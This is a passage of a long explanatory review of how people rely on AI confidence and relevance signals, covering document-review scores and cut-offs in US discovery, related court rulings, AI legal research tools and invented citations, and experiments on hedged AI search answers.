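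That may be common, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people rightly followed high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but their decisions did not improve. The participants also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people were right when a more recent model, GPT-5-mini, was wrong. More than 420 people answered questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers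 would have been right at most 77.8% of the time.

The best rule based on confidence scores reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9. The model's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers to show where people would do better. On the questions where its confidence was lowest, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model, so handing those questions to people would have added about nine wrong answers per 100.

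The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers to each of these questions, with a short explanation of both. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's accuracy alone. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, people's accuracy rose by only 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

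People who see a model's prediction can also decide more accurately than they would alone but less accurately than the model. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested several ways of displaying an image classifier's uncertainty about possible skin cancers. People were right in 53% of cases before they saw the classifier's prediction and 67% afterwards, but the classifier alone was more accurate. People's accuracy rose on every image the classifier got right and fell on every image it got wrong.

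People can outperform the model on low-score cases if they get information that the model lacked or misread. In the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people fact-checked the claims on which an AI system had low confidence. Most forms of AI assistance did not make them more accurate on those claims, but showing them the search results and the evidence the AI had selected did, and this raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. People could judge the evidence for themselves, whereas the step-by-step scores on the medical questions had led people to look up less.

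## Relevance scores and cut-offs in litigation document review

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents relevant to the dispute. The other side must then search its files and hand them over, a process lawyers call discovery. A large company can have millions of emails, chats and reports, so software often scores each document for relevance. Lawyers then choose a cut-off, and the other side usually doesn't see documents that score below it.

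Lawyers who set a cut-off in discovery may have less reason to catch errors than a pharmacist who sees a warning, because a missed document can be one that would have helped their opponent. The federal rules also allow for some misses, since they require a reasonable search rather than an exhaustive one, as Guha, Henderson and Zambrano explain in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022). A common standard is to find 70 to 80% of the relevant documents.

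Since about 2010, lawyers have used classifiers to review documents, a method called technology-assisted review (TAR). They label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the classifier learns to score the rest. A newer approach replaces the labelled examples with a prompt. *Beyond the Bar*, a paper from Relativity and Redgrave Data, reports the first study of this approach in a live legal matter. The researchers gave GPT-4 the kind of written instructions that lawyers already prepare for human reviewers.

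### Scores from 0 to 4

Relativity sells a tool called aiR for Review. Lawyers write a prompt describing what counts as relevant, and a language model reads and scores each document separately. Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* defines the scores as follows.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Highly relevant, with direct and strong evidence |
| 3 | Relevant |
| 2 | Borderline: some of the content might relate to the case |
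| 1 | Not relevant |
| 0 | Highly not relevant, or no useful content |
| −1 | Error: the model could not analyse the document |

The model also writes a rationale for its score and usually quotes supporting passages from documents it rates borderline or higher. In a separate field called the "consideration", it argues against its own prediction by listing the assumptions it made and the facts that could reverse the prediction, which gives a reviewer something to check. But when people read only samples, nobody sees this counterargument for most documents.

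The aiR score rates how strongly a document relates to the case, so, like AI Consult's colours in the Kenyan clinics, it is not quite a confidence score. A document with a clear but minor connection and a document the model can barely interpret could both get a 2. The scale also has no percentages, so lawyers have to check a sample to learn how often documents scored 2 or 3 are relevant.

Relativity warns that scores can shift when the same prompt is run again, typically between neighbouring levels such as 1 and 2. If the cut-off lies between those levels, whether a borderline document is handed to the opposing party can depend on the run. Documents with errors, which are scored −1, need separate handling because a filter that keeps only scores of 2 and above would drop them along with the irrelevant documents.

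In *Anatomy of a Gen AI Review*, Sexton describes how his firm used the scores for a company in a contract dispute, though some details are changed for confidentiality. The other side had made 46 requests, which the team grouped into 10 issues, each with its own prompt. Over 13 rounds, the team tested the prompts on samples totalling 206 documents and reworded the prompts where an attorney disagreed with the model. The model then scored 197,010 documents on every issue.

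Each issue can have its own cut-off. Sexton suggests 3 for a clear-cut issue and 2 for a more nuanced one, so that borderline documents count as relevant. After the results came in, the client chose 2 for every issue, which made 32,172 documents relevant. By then, the company had given the other side estimates of the review's accuracy, based on a random sample of 1,000 documents. Such estimates apply to the final set only if they are calculated with the same cut-off.

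### Recall, precision and elusion

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant, and elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose a model scores 200,000 documents and 40,000 lie above the cut-off. Lawyers check a random sample of the 40,000 and find that 85% of the sample is relevant. The estimated precision is 85%, so about 34,000 of the documents above the cut-off are relevant. To estimate how many relevant documents were missed, the lawyers also need to sample the 160,000 below the cut-off.

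| Elusion | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,200 | 34,000 ÷ 37,200 = 91% |
| 3% | 4,800 | 34,000 ÷ 38,800 = 88% |
| 5% | 8,000 | 34,000 ÷ 42,000 = 81% |

Because so many documents fall below the cut-off, a three-point rise in elusion (the share of those documents that are relevant) lowers recall by ten points. The opposing party receives only documents from above the cut-off, so it can work out precision but cannot tell whether recall is 91% or 81%.

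Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision. The cost rule sets the cut-off by weighing the harm from missing a document against the cost of reading one more. Guha and colleagues point out that in discovery the producing side pays for the reading, while the requesting side is harmed by a miss. The cheapest cut-off for the producing side may therefore be much too high once the requesting side's losses are counted as well.

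### Tests against lawyers' decisions

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, compared aiR with human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter. A pre-publication version reported 89% recall and 85% precision. The published version reports 83.9% and 84.7%, which raises the share of relevant documents missed from 11% to about 16%. Results varied by document type and were more mixed when the model had to identify the issue a document concerned, which it must do in a review with a separate cut-off for each issue.

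Keeling's *Results Are In* reports a newer study by his law firm, Redgrave. The study used about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, as Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR*. A document was relevant only if it contained evidence about compliance with federal requirements, not if it merely mentioned opioid sales. One review used aiR, and another used a trained classifier with a team of 24 people. An expert then judged a random sample without seeing aiR's scores.

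| | aiR | Classifier and review team |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

The aiR review missed far fewer relevant documents and took much less labour. But judging from the figures, it also selected almost twice as many documents, and a review that selects more documents generally finds more of the relevant ones. Comparing the reviews at the same number of selected documents would show how much of the difference in recall comes from better scoring and how much from a lower cut-off.

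The expert later re-examined 151 documents that he had called irrelevant and aiR had called relevant, this time able to see the model's rationale. He changed his decision on 10. He had probably misjudged some of these the first time, but a fluent rationale may also have persuaded him, as written explanations persuaded lay people judging photographs of moles.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court considered how much of this information the requesting side can demand. The plaintiffs, Premium subscribers, accuse LinkedIn of monopolizing professional social networking. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes the dispute.

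In May 2026, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it would run 25 search strings over the files of 19 people and use aiR on the 204,444 documents that matched. When the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn said that it had used no training examples, that aiR was making the final decision on relevance, and that people were checking samples from each relevance category.

The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid LinkedIn from using the search strings and to make it run aiR on all the files. They also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the model. On June 30, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the Northern District of California denied every request.

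She found that the plaintiffs had not shown any of the search strings to be too narrow. Running aiR on everything would also have been a heavy burden, since two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. She told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days.

Search strings can also distort the accuracy figures, because a document that matches none of them never gets a score. If the strings catch 80% of the relevant documents and the model finds 90% of those, the review finds only 72% of all relevant documents, but a recall estimate based on the scored documents alone would be 90%.

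eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes Judge Beeler's two reasons for denying the request for the elusion figures. First, an earlier order in the case required a party to disclose only that it intended to use TAR, and she counted aiR as a form of TAR. Second, courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning inquiries into how the other side searched for documents, unless the requesting side can show a specific deficiency in what it received. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents in the review.

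ComplexDiscovery notes that only the producing side has the data needed to measure elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant), yet the requesting side must show a gap in the production before it can see the result. The requesting side can look for missing email threads or compare the documents with other sources, but those methods reveal only some kinds of gap.

Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* observes that the plaintiffs were in effect asking for the results of quality checks that LinkedIn had already described. If LinkedIn's samples were random and included documents marked irrelevant, it could have calculated elusion from them with little extra work, even if a full audit would have been burdensome.

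In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. Peck is a retired judge who wrote the first judicial opinion approving TAR, in 2012. Judge Beeler's order in *Schulte* does not bind other courts, and she did not have to decide whether the model was accurate enough, because the plaintiffs never challenged its role.

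### James v. Cerebras Systems

A week later, another magistrate judge in the same district entered an agreed protocol in *James v. Cerebras Systems* that includes much of what the LinkedIn plaintiffs had wanted. Under the protocol, described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a side that uses AI for review must disclose the model and its version, how it narrowed the set of documents beforehand, and every prompt. It must report any later change to a prompt within three business days.

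To validate the review, the protocol also requires the producing side to check a sample of the documents that the AI excluded. The sample must be large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The parties expect elusion, the share of excluded documents that are actually relevant, to be no more than 3%.

Such a sample needs about 2,400 documents by the standard formula. If 3% of a random sample that size were relevant, the true rate would probably lie between 2.3% and 3.7%. Recall in the example of 200,000 documents would then be between 85% and 90%, assuming the precision figure is exact.

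A limit on elusion does not guarantee good recall when relevant documents are rare. In the opioid study, the classifier and its review team had an elusion rate of 3% but missed 36% of the relevant documents. If only 3% of a company's documents were relevant, it could hand over nothing and still meet a 3% limit on elusion. An agreement therefore needs a minimum recall as well.

Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) concludes that a party who wants these figures should negotiate for them at the start. The parties in *Schulte* negotiated their protocol in 2023, and it mentioned only TAR. Minerva26 also describes the two judges as having opposite instincts about whether generative AI is a form of TAR. That probably overstates the difference, because the parties in *Cerebras* had agreed on the terms, so the judge had no dispute over them to resolve.

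### Hiding documents behind a good recall figure

Guha and colleagues list many ways to keep damaging documents out of a review while still reporting good recall. Some involve manipulating the cut-off, and others affect the scores before anyone applies it.

Guha and colleagues take their main example from a patent dispute between Qualcomm and Broadcom. Qualcomm denied taking part in an industry group called the Joint Video Team, but it had failed to hand over 21 emails from the group's mailing list that showed otherwise. Qualcomm had not used technology-assisted review (TAR), but the researchers ask how a company in its position could have used it to hide the emails.

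Such a company could use the cut-off to exclude documents on one issue, especially if each issue has its own cut-off. Suppose 30,000 relevant documents concern prices and 1,000 concern safety. Raising the cut-off for safety from 2 to 3 might remove half the safety documents but would lower overall recall by less than 2 percentage points.

In some forms of technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label documents in rounds and the classifier keeps learning until they stop, so the choice of when to stop can decide whether a particular document is found. Guha and colleagues simulated this with 1,329 irrelevant emails, one relevant document as a starting example and one more for the classifier to find. The classifier confidently rejected the second relevant document until about the 400th round, so a team that stopped after 300 rounds would have missed it. This was a single test of a very simple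 model.

A company can also bias the training sample. If the irrelevant examples include many emails from other mailing lists, the classifier may learn to reject mailing-list emails in general. Combining requests can have a similar effect, because a classifier trained on 100,000 relevant patent documents and 21 JVT emails can do very well in training without learning to recognize the emails.

A single recall figure can hide all of these failures. Guha and colleagues give this example:

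| Type of document | Relevant | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reports | 800 | 700 | 87.5% |
| Emails | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |

The overall figure of 75% meets the usual standard, although the review missed three-quarters of the emails.

The same issue came up in *Epic v. Apple*. In a court filing, Epic complained that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple produced were versions of one automatically generated email. Epic argued that by counting these emails, Apple could report recall above 75% while finding only 57% of the other relevant documents. The arithmetic is correct. If Apple found all 2.2 million emails and 1.6 million of 2.8 million other relevant documents, its recall would be 3.8 million out of 5 million, or 76%. Epic's argument does not prove that Apple meant to hide anything.

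Validation also relies on labels from the producing side's lawyers. If they mark a damaging document in the sample as irrelevant, it doesn't count as a miss. Reported figures can be far off for other reasons too. In an airline antitrust case, the reported precision was 58%, but only 16.7% of the 3.5 million documents the plaintiffs received were relevant.

Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but preventable. Courts can already punish lawyers who deliberately alter or conceal documents. Attempts to hide documents often succeed only in part, and the opponent may find the missing documents by questioning witnesses or running other searches, as Broadcom did. The opponent can also negotiate for random samples, the removal of duplicates, and a separate recall figure for each request and type of document. In the example above, a separate figure for emails would reveal the problem.

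Guha and colleagues' argument is weaker for choices that are legal and look reasonable. Lawyers may have an ordinary reason to stop early or report only overall recall, and an opponent can rarely prove that they had a hidden one. Reporting recall separately for each group of documents also requires enough relevant documents in each group. In Sexton's review of 197,010 documents, the rarest issue accounted for 0.36% of those selected, or about 116 documents. A random sample of 1,000 from the full set would contain fewer than one of them on average. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that some groups are too small to measure and that there is too little data to know how common abuse is.

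### What changes with a prompted model

Guha and colleagues wrote about classifiers that learn from labelled documents. Some of their concerns don't apply to aiR, which has no training set for lawyers to bias. An employee can't train it to ignore JVT emails by filling a mailbox with thousands of irrelevant drafts that mention the group. It scores every document it receives, so lawyers don't decide when to stop training it, and a large request can't crowd out a small one in training. Guha and colleagues suggested models that need only a description as a possible remedy for corrupted training data, but found none in commercial use in 2022.

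Their points about cut-offs, validation samples and overall recall apply in full, because lawyers still make those choices after the model scores the documents. Lawyers also decide which files and search strings to use. aiR reads text extracted by other software, so it can still miss a document that was badly scanned.

The prompt takes over much of the role of the training examples. If it defines participation in the JVT as attending meetings, the model may reject mailing-list emails throughout the collection. A company could try several prompts, choose the one that leaves out the documents it worries about, and defend the wording as a reasonable reading of the request. But a prompt is in plain language, so an opposing lawyer who receives it can spot a narrow definition without an engineer's help. The disclosure of prompts in *Cerebras* is therefore a useful safeguard.

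Repeated testing also lets a company overstate how well its prompt works. Sexton warns that anyone who changes the prompt after validation must validate it again on a new sample, because the new prompt may suit the old sample better than the rest of the documents. A company could also run the same prompt several times and report only the best result. The parties can prevent this by agreeing to fix the prompt, model version and cut-off before anyone draws the final sample, and by requiring the company to report every validation run.

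### How much should the other side see?

Lawyers who favour limited disclosure argue that the side holding the documents is best placed to decide how to search them. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, say that an opponent who wants an audit should need concrete evidence that documents are missing, as with any other search method. Otherwise, general unease about AI would be enough to justify inspecting a company's internal process.

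Disclosure also costs money. Guha and colleagues cite defence lawyers who say that long negotiations over TAR can cancel out its savings. Companies might then return to keyword searches or manual review, which often lack a rigorous measure of quality. Disclosing prompts may also reveal a lawyer's thinking about the case. A writer at eDiscovery Today was surprised that the *Cerebras* parties agreed to disclose theirs instead of treating them as confidential work product.

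The case for more disclosure is that without it, the requesting side has to trust its opponent. Labaton's *TAR and Feather Them* summarizes an argument that people should check a sample of the documents the AI leaves out, and that validation is necessary in complex cases that use new technology.

Cameron argues in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* that even recall and precision are not enough, because they don't show whether a model's summaries or explanations are sound. That objection is weaker when the only question is which documents to hand over. His stronger point is that TAR went through blind, independent tests and generative AI has had no equivalent. The opioid study partly answers this because it used a blinded expert, but it covers only one collection, and the vendor published Keeling's account of the study on its own blog.

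Guha and colleagues favour better measurements over full disclosure of the process. A few figures, such as recall for each issue, elusion and the chosen cut-off, can show a serious failure without revealing any confidential document. They also suggest that an independent expert, bound to secrecy, could examine the system and data. In Sexton's case, the company voluntarily shared a description of its process and ranges for recall and precision, and the other side responded well.

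Such figures are still only as reliable as the document labels used to calculate them. The US Department of Justice's model agreements for antitrust cases therefore let department staff review documents that the company has marked as irrelevant.

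## Legal research tools and invented citations

In document review, aiR gives lawyers a score for every document. When lawyers ask an AI research assistant about the law, they usually get a fluent answer that cites court decisions and statutes but has no score. They can easily take those citations as evidence that the answer is right.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented material, records that the lawyers stood by the citations when challenged. They submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

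Companies that sell AI research tools to lawyers try to prevent invented citations with retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a legal database, then passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer with links to them. This makes invented cases less likely, but the answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong documents or the model misinterprets what it receives.

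### What lawyers see when support is thin

Two databases, Westlaw and Lexis, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Thomson Reuters' *Use Deep Research*, a help page for one of Westlaw's assistants, warns that the tool is occasionally inaccurate and that lawyers should never rely on its summary in a brief without further research. Thomson Reuters' *Skill*, a help page for its CoCounsel assistant, says that answers may contain errors and always need checking. Neither page mentions a confidence score. Like a score of 80% on every answer, a general warning doesn't help lawyers identify the weak ones.

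LexisNexis software marks individual citations. It provides no link for a citation it cannot verify, and its result lists show an "At Risk" alert beside potentially problematic cases (LexisNexis, 2025). According to a company announcement republished by Content Engine, a newer feature flags citations in a draft when it cannot confirm that they exist. These marks concern only the cited decision, so an answer can still misstate a decision that is real and in good standing.

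Vincent, an assistant sold by Clio, comes closer to expressing uncertainty. Clio says Vincent's answers include a section for exceptions and caveats, such as unsettled law, and a relevance score for each source. As in document review, the score measures relevance, not the chance of being right.

Paxton, a smaller company, rates its answers as low, medium or high confidence. When the feature launched, LawNext (2024) reported that Paxton considered language models' own confidence scores an unreliable guide to accuracy. *Confidence Indicator*, Paxton's help page, shows three versions of a question about child custody. A vague request for help with family law in Pennsylvania and New York City got a low rating. Adding facts about the family raised the rating to medium, and asking what courts in each state consider raised it to high.

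Paxton presents the rating as a measure of reliability, but in these examples it rises as the question gets more specific. A precise question can still get a wrong answer. The help page encourages users to reword a question until the rating improves, and it doesn't give the share of right answers at each level, so a lawyer can't tell how often an answer rated "high" is wrong.

### The Stanford tests of 2024

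In early 2024, LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims by putting 202 legal questions to three commercial assistants. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools fail. The set included bar exam questions, points on which courts disagree, recently changed law, simple facts about cases, and 22 questions that rested on a false premise. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand.

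An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it. A hallucinated answer contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. This category is much broader than invented cases. An incomplete answer was a refusal or a correct answer without citations. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
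|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI and much less often than Westlaw's assistant. But it gave a complete answer to only 38% of the questions, and nearly half of those answers were wrong or badly supported.

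Ask Practical Law AI covers less ground than the other two. It searches a library of practice articles written by Thomson Reuters lawyers, and the company said in response to the study that it had designed the tool to refuse questions outside that library. It called the test unfair because many of the questions needed primary law, meaning statutes and court decisions. The limited library explains the many refusals, but not the errors in the answers the tool did give. On abortion, for example, it stated that courts still apply the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. One of the articles it cited had the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

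The rates come from early versions of these products answering deliberately difficult questions, so they don't show how often today's versions fail in ordinary work. LexisNexis released a second-generation tool soon after the test. Magesh and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which hallucinated more often than the assistants, but GPT-4 had no legal database and they had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

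### Newer tools in 2025

Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports a July 2025 test of three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. Practising lawyers also answered the same questions without generative AI.

In Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025), the products averaged about 80% for accuracy and the lawyers averaged 71%, although fewer of the lawyers' answers scored zero. The legal products were no more accurate than ChatGPT but scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources.

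The products rarely declined to answer. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported that they could not find the right documents for eight questions, and Alexi did so for two. Technical faults left another three questions unanswered by Midpage and four by Counsel Stack. Midpage had the most of these cases, with 11 questions, or about 5% of the total. Most of the lost marks must therefore have come from answers without any notice of missing documents.

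ChatGPT sometimes told the user that it could not find a particular law or judgment, then answered from general knowledge, which earned it partial credit. This is more useful to a lawyer than a refusal, provided that anyone who copies the answer into a memo also copies the caveat.

Westlaw and Lexis are missing from the results. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that every market leader is absent, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores may come from the products that did well.

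### Does a citation show that an answer is right?

A working link shows that a source exists, but not that it supports the claim or that the claim is still good law. When Magesh and colleagues tried the abortion question on Lexis+ AI before the main test, it also relied on the abandoned standard. It linked to a real decision that no court had overturned, and a symbol beside the citation marked that decision as sound. But the answer depended on an older case described in the decision, and the Supreme Court had overruled that case.

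Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it. But Westlaw's assistant cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what it held, and only someone who read the decision would notice. The researchers measured the tools' errors but did not test how often the citations mislead lawyers.

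A missing citation may be a warning that a claim is unreliable. In many answers, Westlaw's assistant stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the text first and then suppressed links to cases that the database had flagged as bad law. If so, the software used the flag to remove the link but left the claim in place. Telling the reader that the supporting case was no longer good law would have been far more useful.

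### Filings that courts have caught

Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers decisions from dozens of countries in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

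Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the database in October, when it listed 1,492 cases from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts named the tool in only 117 of the lawyers' cases. About half of those involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers.

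The quarterly count has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But courts would also catch fewer errors if the tools had shifted from inventing cases to misquoting real ones, and the newest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

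None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that a case becomes known only when someone gets caught and the court reports it. Even the known cases are hard to count. In early June, Charlotin listed 1,058 in the United States, while Lexis had put its warning notice on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

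### United States v. Farris

In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), CoCounsel, a tool built for lawyers, produced false citations, all of them to real authorities. John Farris had appealed a sentence increase he received for leading others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. Howe spent six hours adding to the draft and repeated the process for the reply brief.

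The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The brief also said the court had reversed a similar increase in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld that increase.

On 23 February 2026, the court ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how he had checked the citations. Howe admitted he had not adequately reviewed or verified the draft. He said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had never used it this way for an appeal.

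The court gave Howe credit for his candour and his clean record over 40 years. But on 3 April it refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It also ordered new briefs from a new lawyer, which delayed Farris's appeal.

A tool that checks only whether a citation exists would have passed all three of Howe's citations. Searching each source for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotations within minutes, but someone had to read *Washington* to discover that it had been decided the other way.

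### Would a confidence score lead lawyers to check more?

The Sixth Circuit emphasized that lawyers must verify every citation they submit, whatever tool they use. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. So no confidence score is high enough to let a lawyer skip this check for a court filing.

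That strictness makes sense because small risks add up over a brief. If each of 20 citations had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 33%. A confidence score could still help a lawyer decide which cases to read in full, or when to stop trusting the tool and start the research again. The score would have more influence on work that no court sees, such as a quick answer to a client.

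Experiments with people other than lawyers suggest that a score could lead to more checking or less. An uncertainty chart made pharmacists more willing to overrule the software, but lay people opened linked sources less often when each step of a medical answer had a score. If lawyers reacted as the lay people did, they would open the cited decisions less often and could miss a misquotation like Howe's. A vendor could test this by planting false quotations in research memos, showing confidence scores to half of the lawyers who review them, and recording which sources each lawyer opens.

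## Search engines that answer, hedge or decline

Since 2023, the large search companies have added answers written by language models to their lists of links. People who use a search engine, unlike lawyers filing citations, have no professional duty to check what they find, and many want a quick answer. For each search, a company can show the answer as it is, show it with some sign of doubt, or show only the links.

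### Choosing a car

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from Microsoft Research. In the first, run in spring 2023, 90 people in the United States played the owner of a delivery business who had to choose between two SUVs. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Fifty-one participants used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in plain sentences, and the rest used an ordinary search engine built on Bing.

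Each person made five choices. For the last one, the researchers picked the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, a car whose cargo space the model usually got wrong. The model tended to give the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one.

| | Ordinary search | Model-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
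| Right choices, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

On the last pair, all 51 people who used the model chose the car its answers favoured, and 27 of them chose wrongly. Most of those who asked once and got a wrong answer had pasted the question from the instructions, while people who reworded it tended to get the right figures. Nobody who received the wrong figure questioned it, and users of the two tools rated them about equally reliable.

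The second experiment, which involved 120 people and three choices, added a warning colour. It used the older GPT-3, which gave the researchers access to token probabilities. The tool coloured a measurement red if its token probability was 50% or less, and one group also saw the other measurements in green. For a figure such as 47.2, the researchers used only the probability of "47". This avoids averaging probabilities across tokens, which can hide doubt when a display shades whole words.

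On the last choice, where the model's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks alone and 58% of those who saw red and green. The gain came mostly from people who asked a follow-up question. Among those whose first query requested the full comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without. On the previous pair, where the answer was right, only 5 of 24 people with colours asked one, so the colours caused little needless checking.

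The researchers made the conditions favourable by giving the model the correct measurements in advance for every query except the first one on the last pair. A red mark therefore usually meant an error, and a second query usually corrected it, whereas a real service might repeat its mistake. The experiment is good evidence that people act on a warning that tracks errors, though more than four in ten still chose the wrong car. It does little to show that token probabilities would produce such a warning in ordinary use.

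### "I'm not sure, but"

A search engine can also express uncertainty in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chosen the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong.

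In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. It was first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like").

| What people saw | Agreement with the AI answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
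| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |

(People without AI answers "agreed" when they happened to reach the same conclusion.)

First-person hedges clearly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but those changes could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear".

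Within each group, first-person hedges changed people's accuracy less than impersonal ones did. When the model was wrong, a first-person hedge raised accuracy from 44% to 52%, and an impersonal hedge raised it from 33% to 48%. When the model was right, the first-person hedge lowered accuracy from 92% to 89%, and the impersonal hedge lowered it from 95% to 83%. Even when the model's wrong answers carried no hedge, the first-person group was more accurate (44%) than people who never saw a hedge (33%). Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, while the impersonal wording made them warier mainly of the answer it came with.

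The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges still helped because half the answers were wrong, which made any extra caution worthwhile. If only one answer in ten were wrong and the effects stayed the same size, a randomly placed first-person hedge would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points. A search engine that is usually right therefore needs to hedge mainly on its wrong answers.

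The wording of an answer also affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 0% of answers that opened with "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". The rate for a plain "I would answer it's" was 68%, higher than for "I'm pretty sure it's", even though that phrase sounds confident. All the published rates are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, the stock phrase a company picks for doubtful answers affects how many readers will ignore them.

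### Marking doubtful text or removing it

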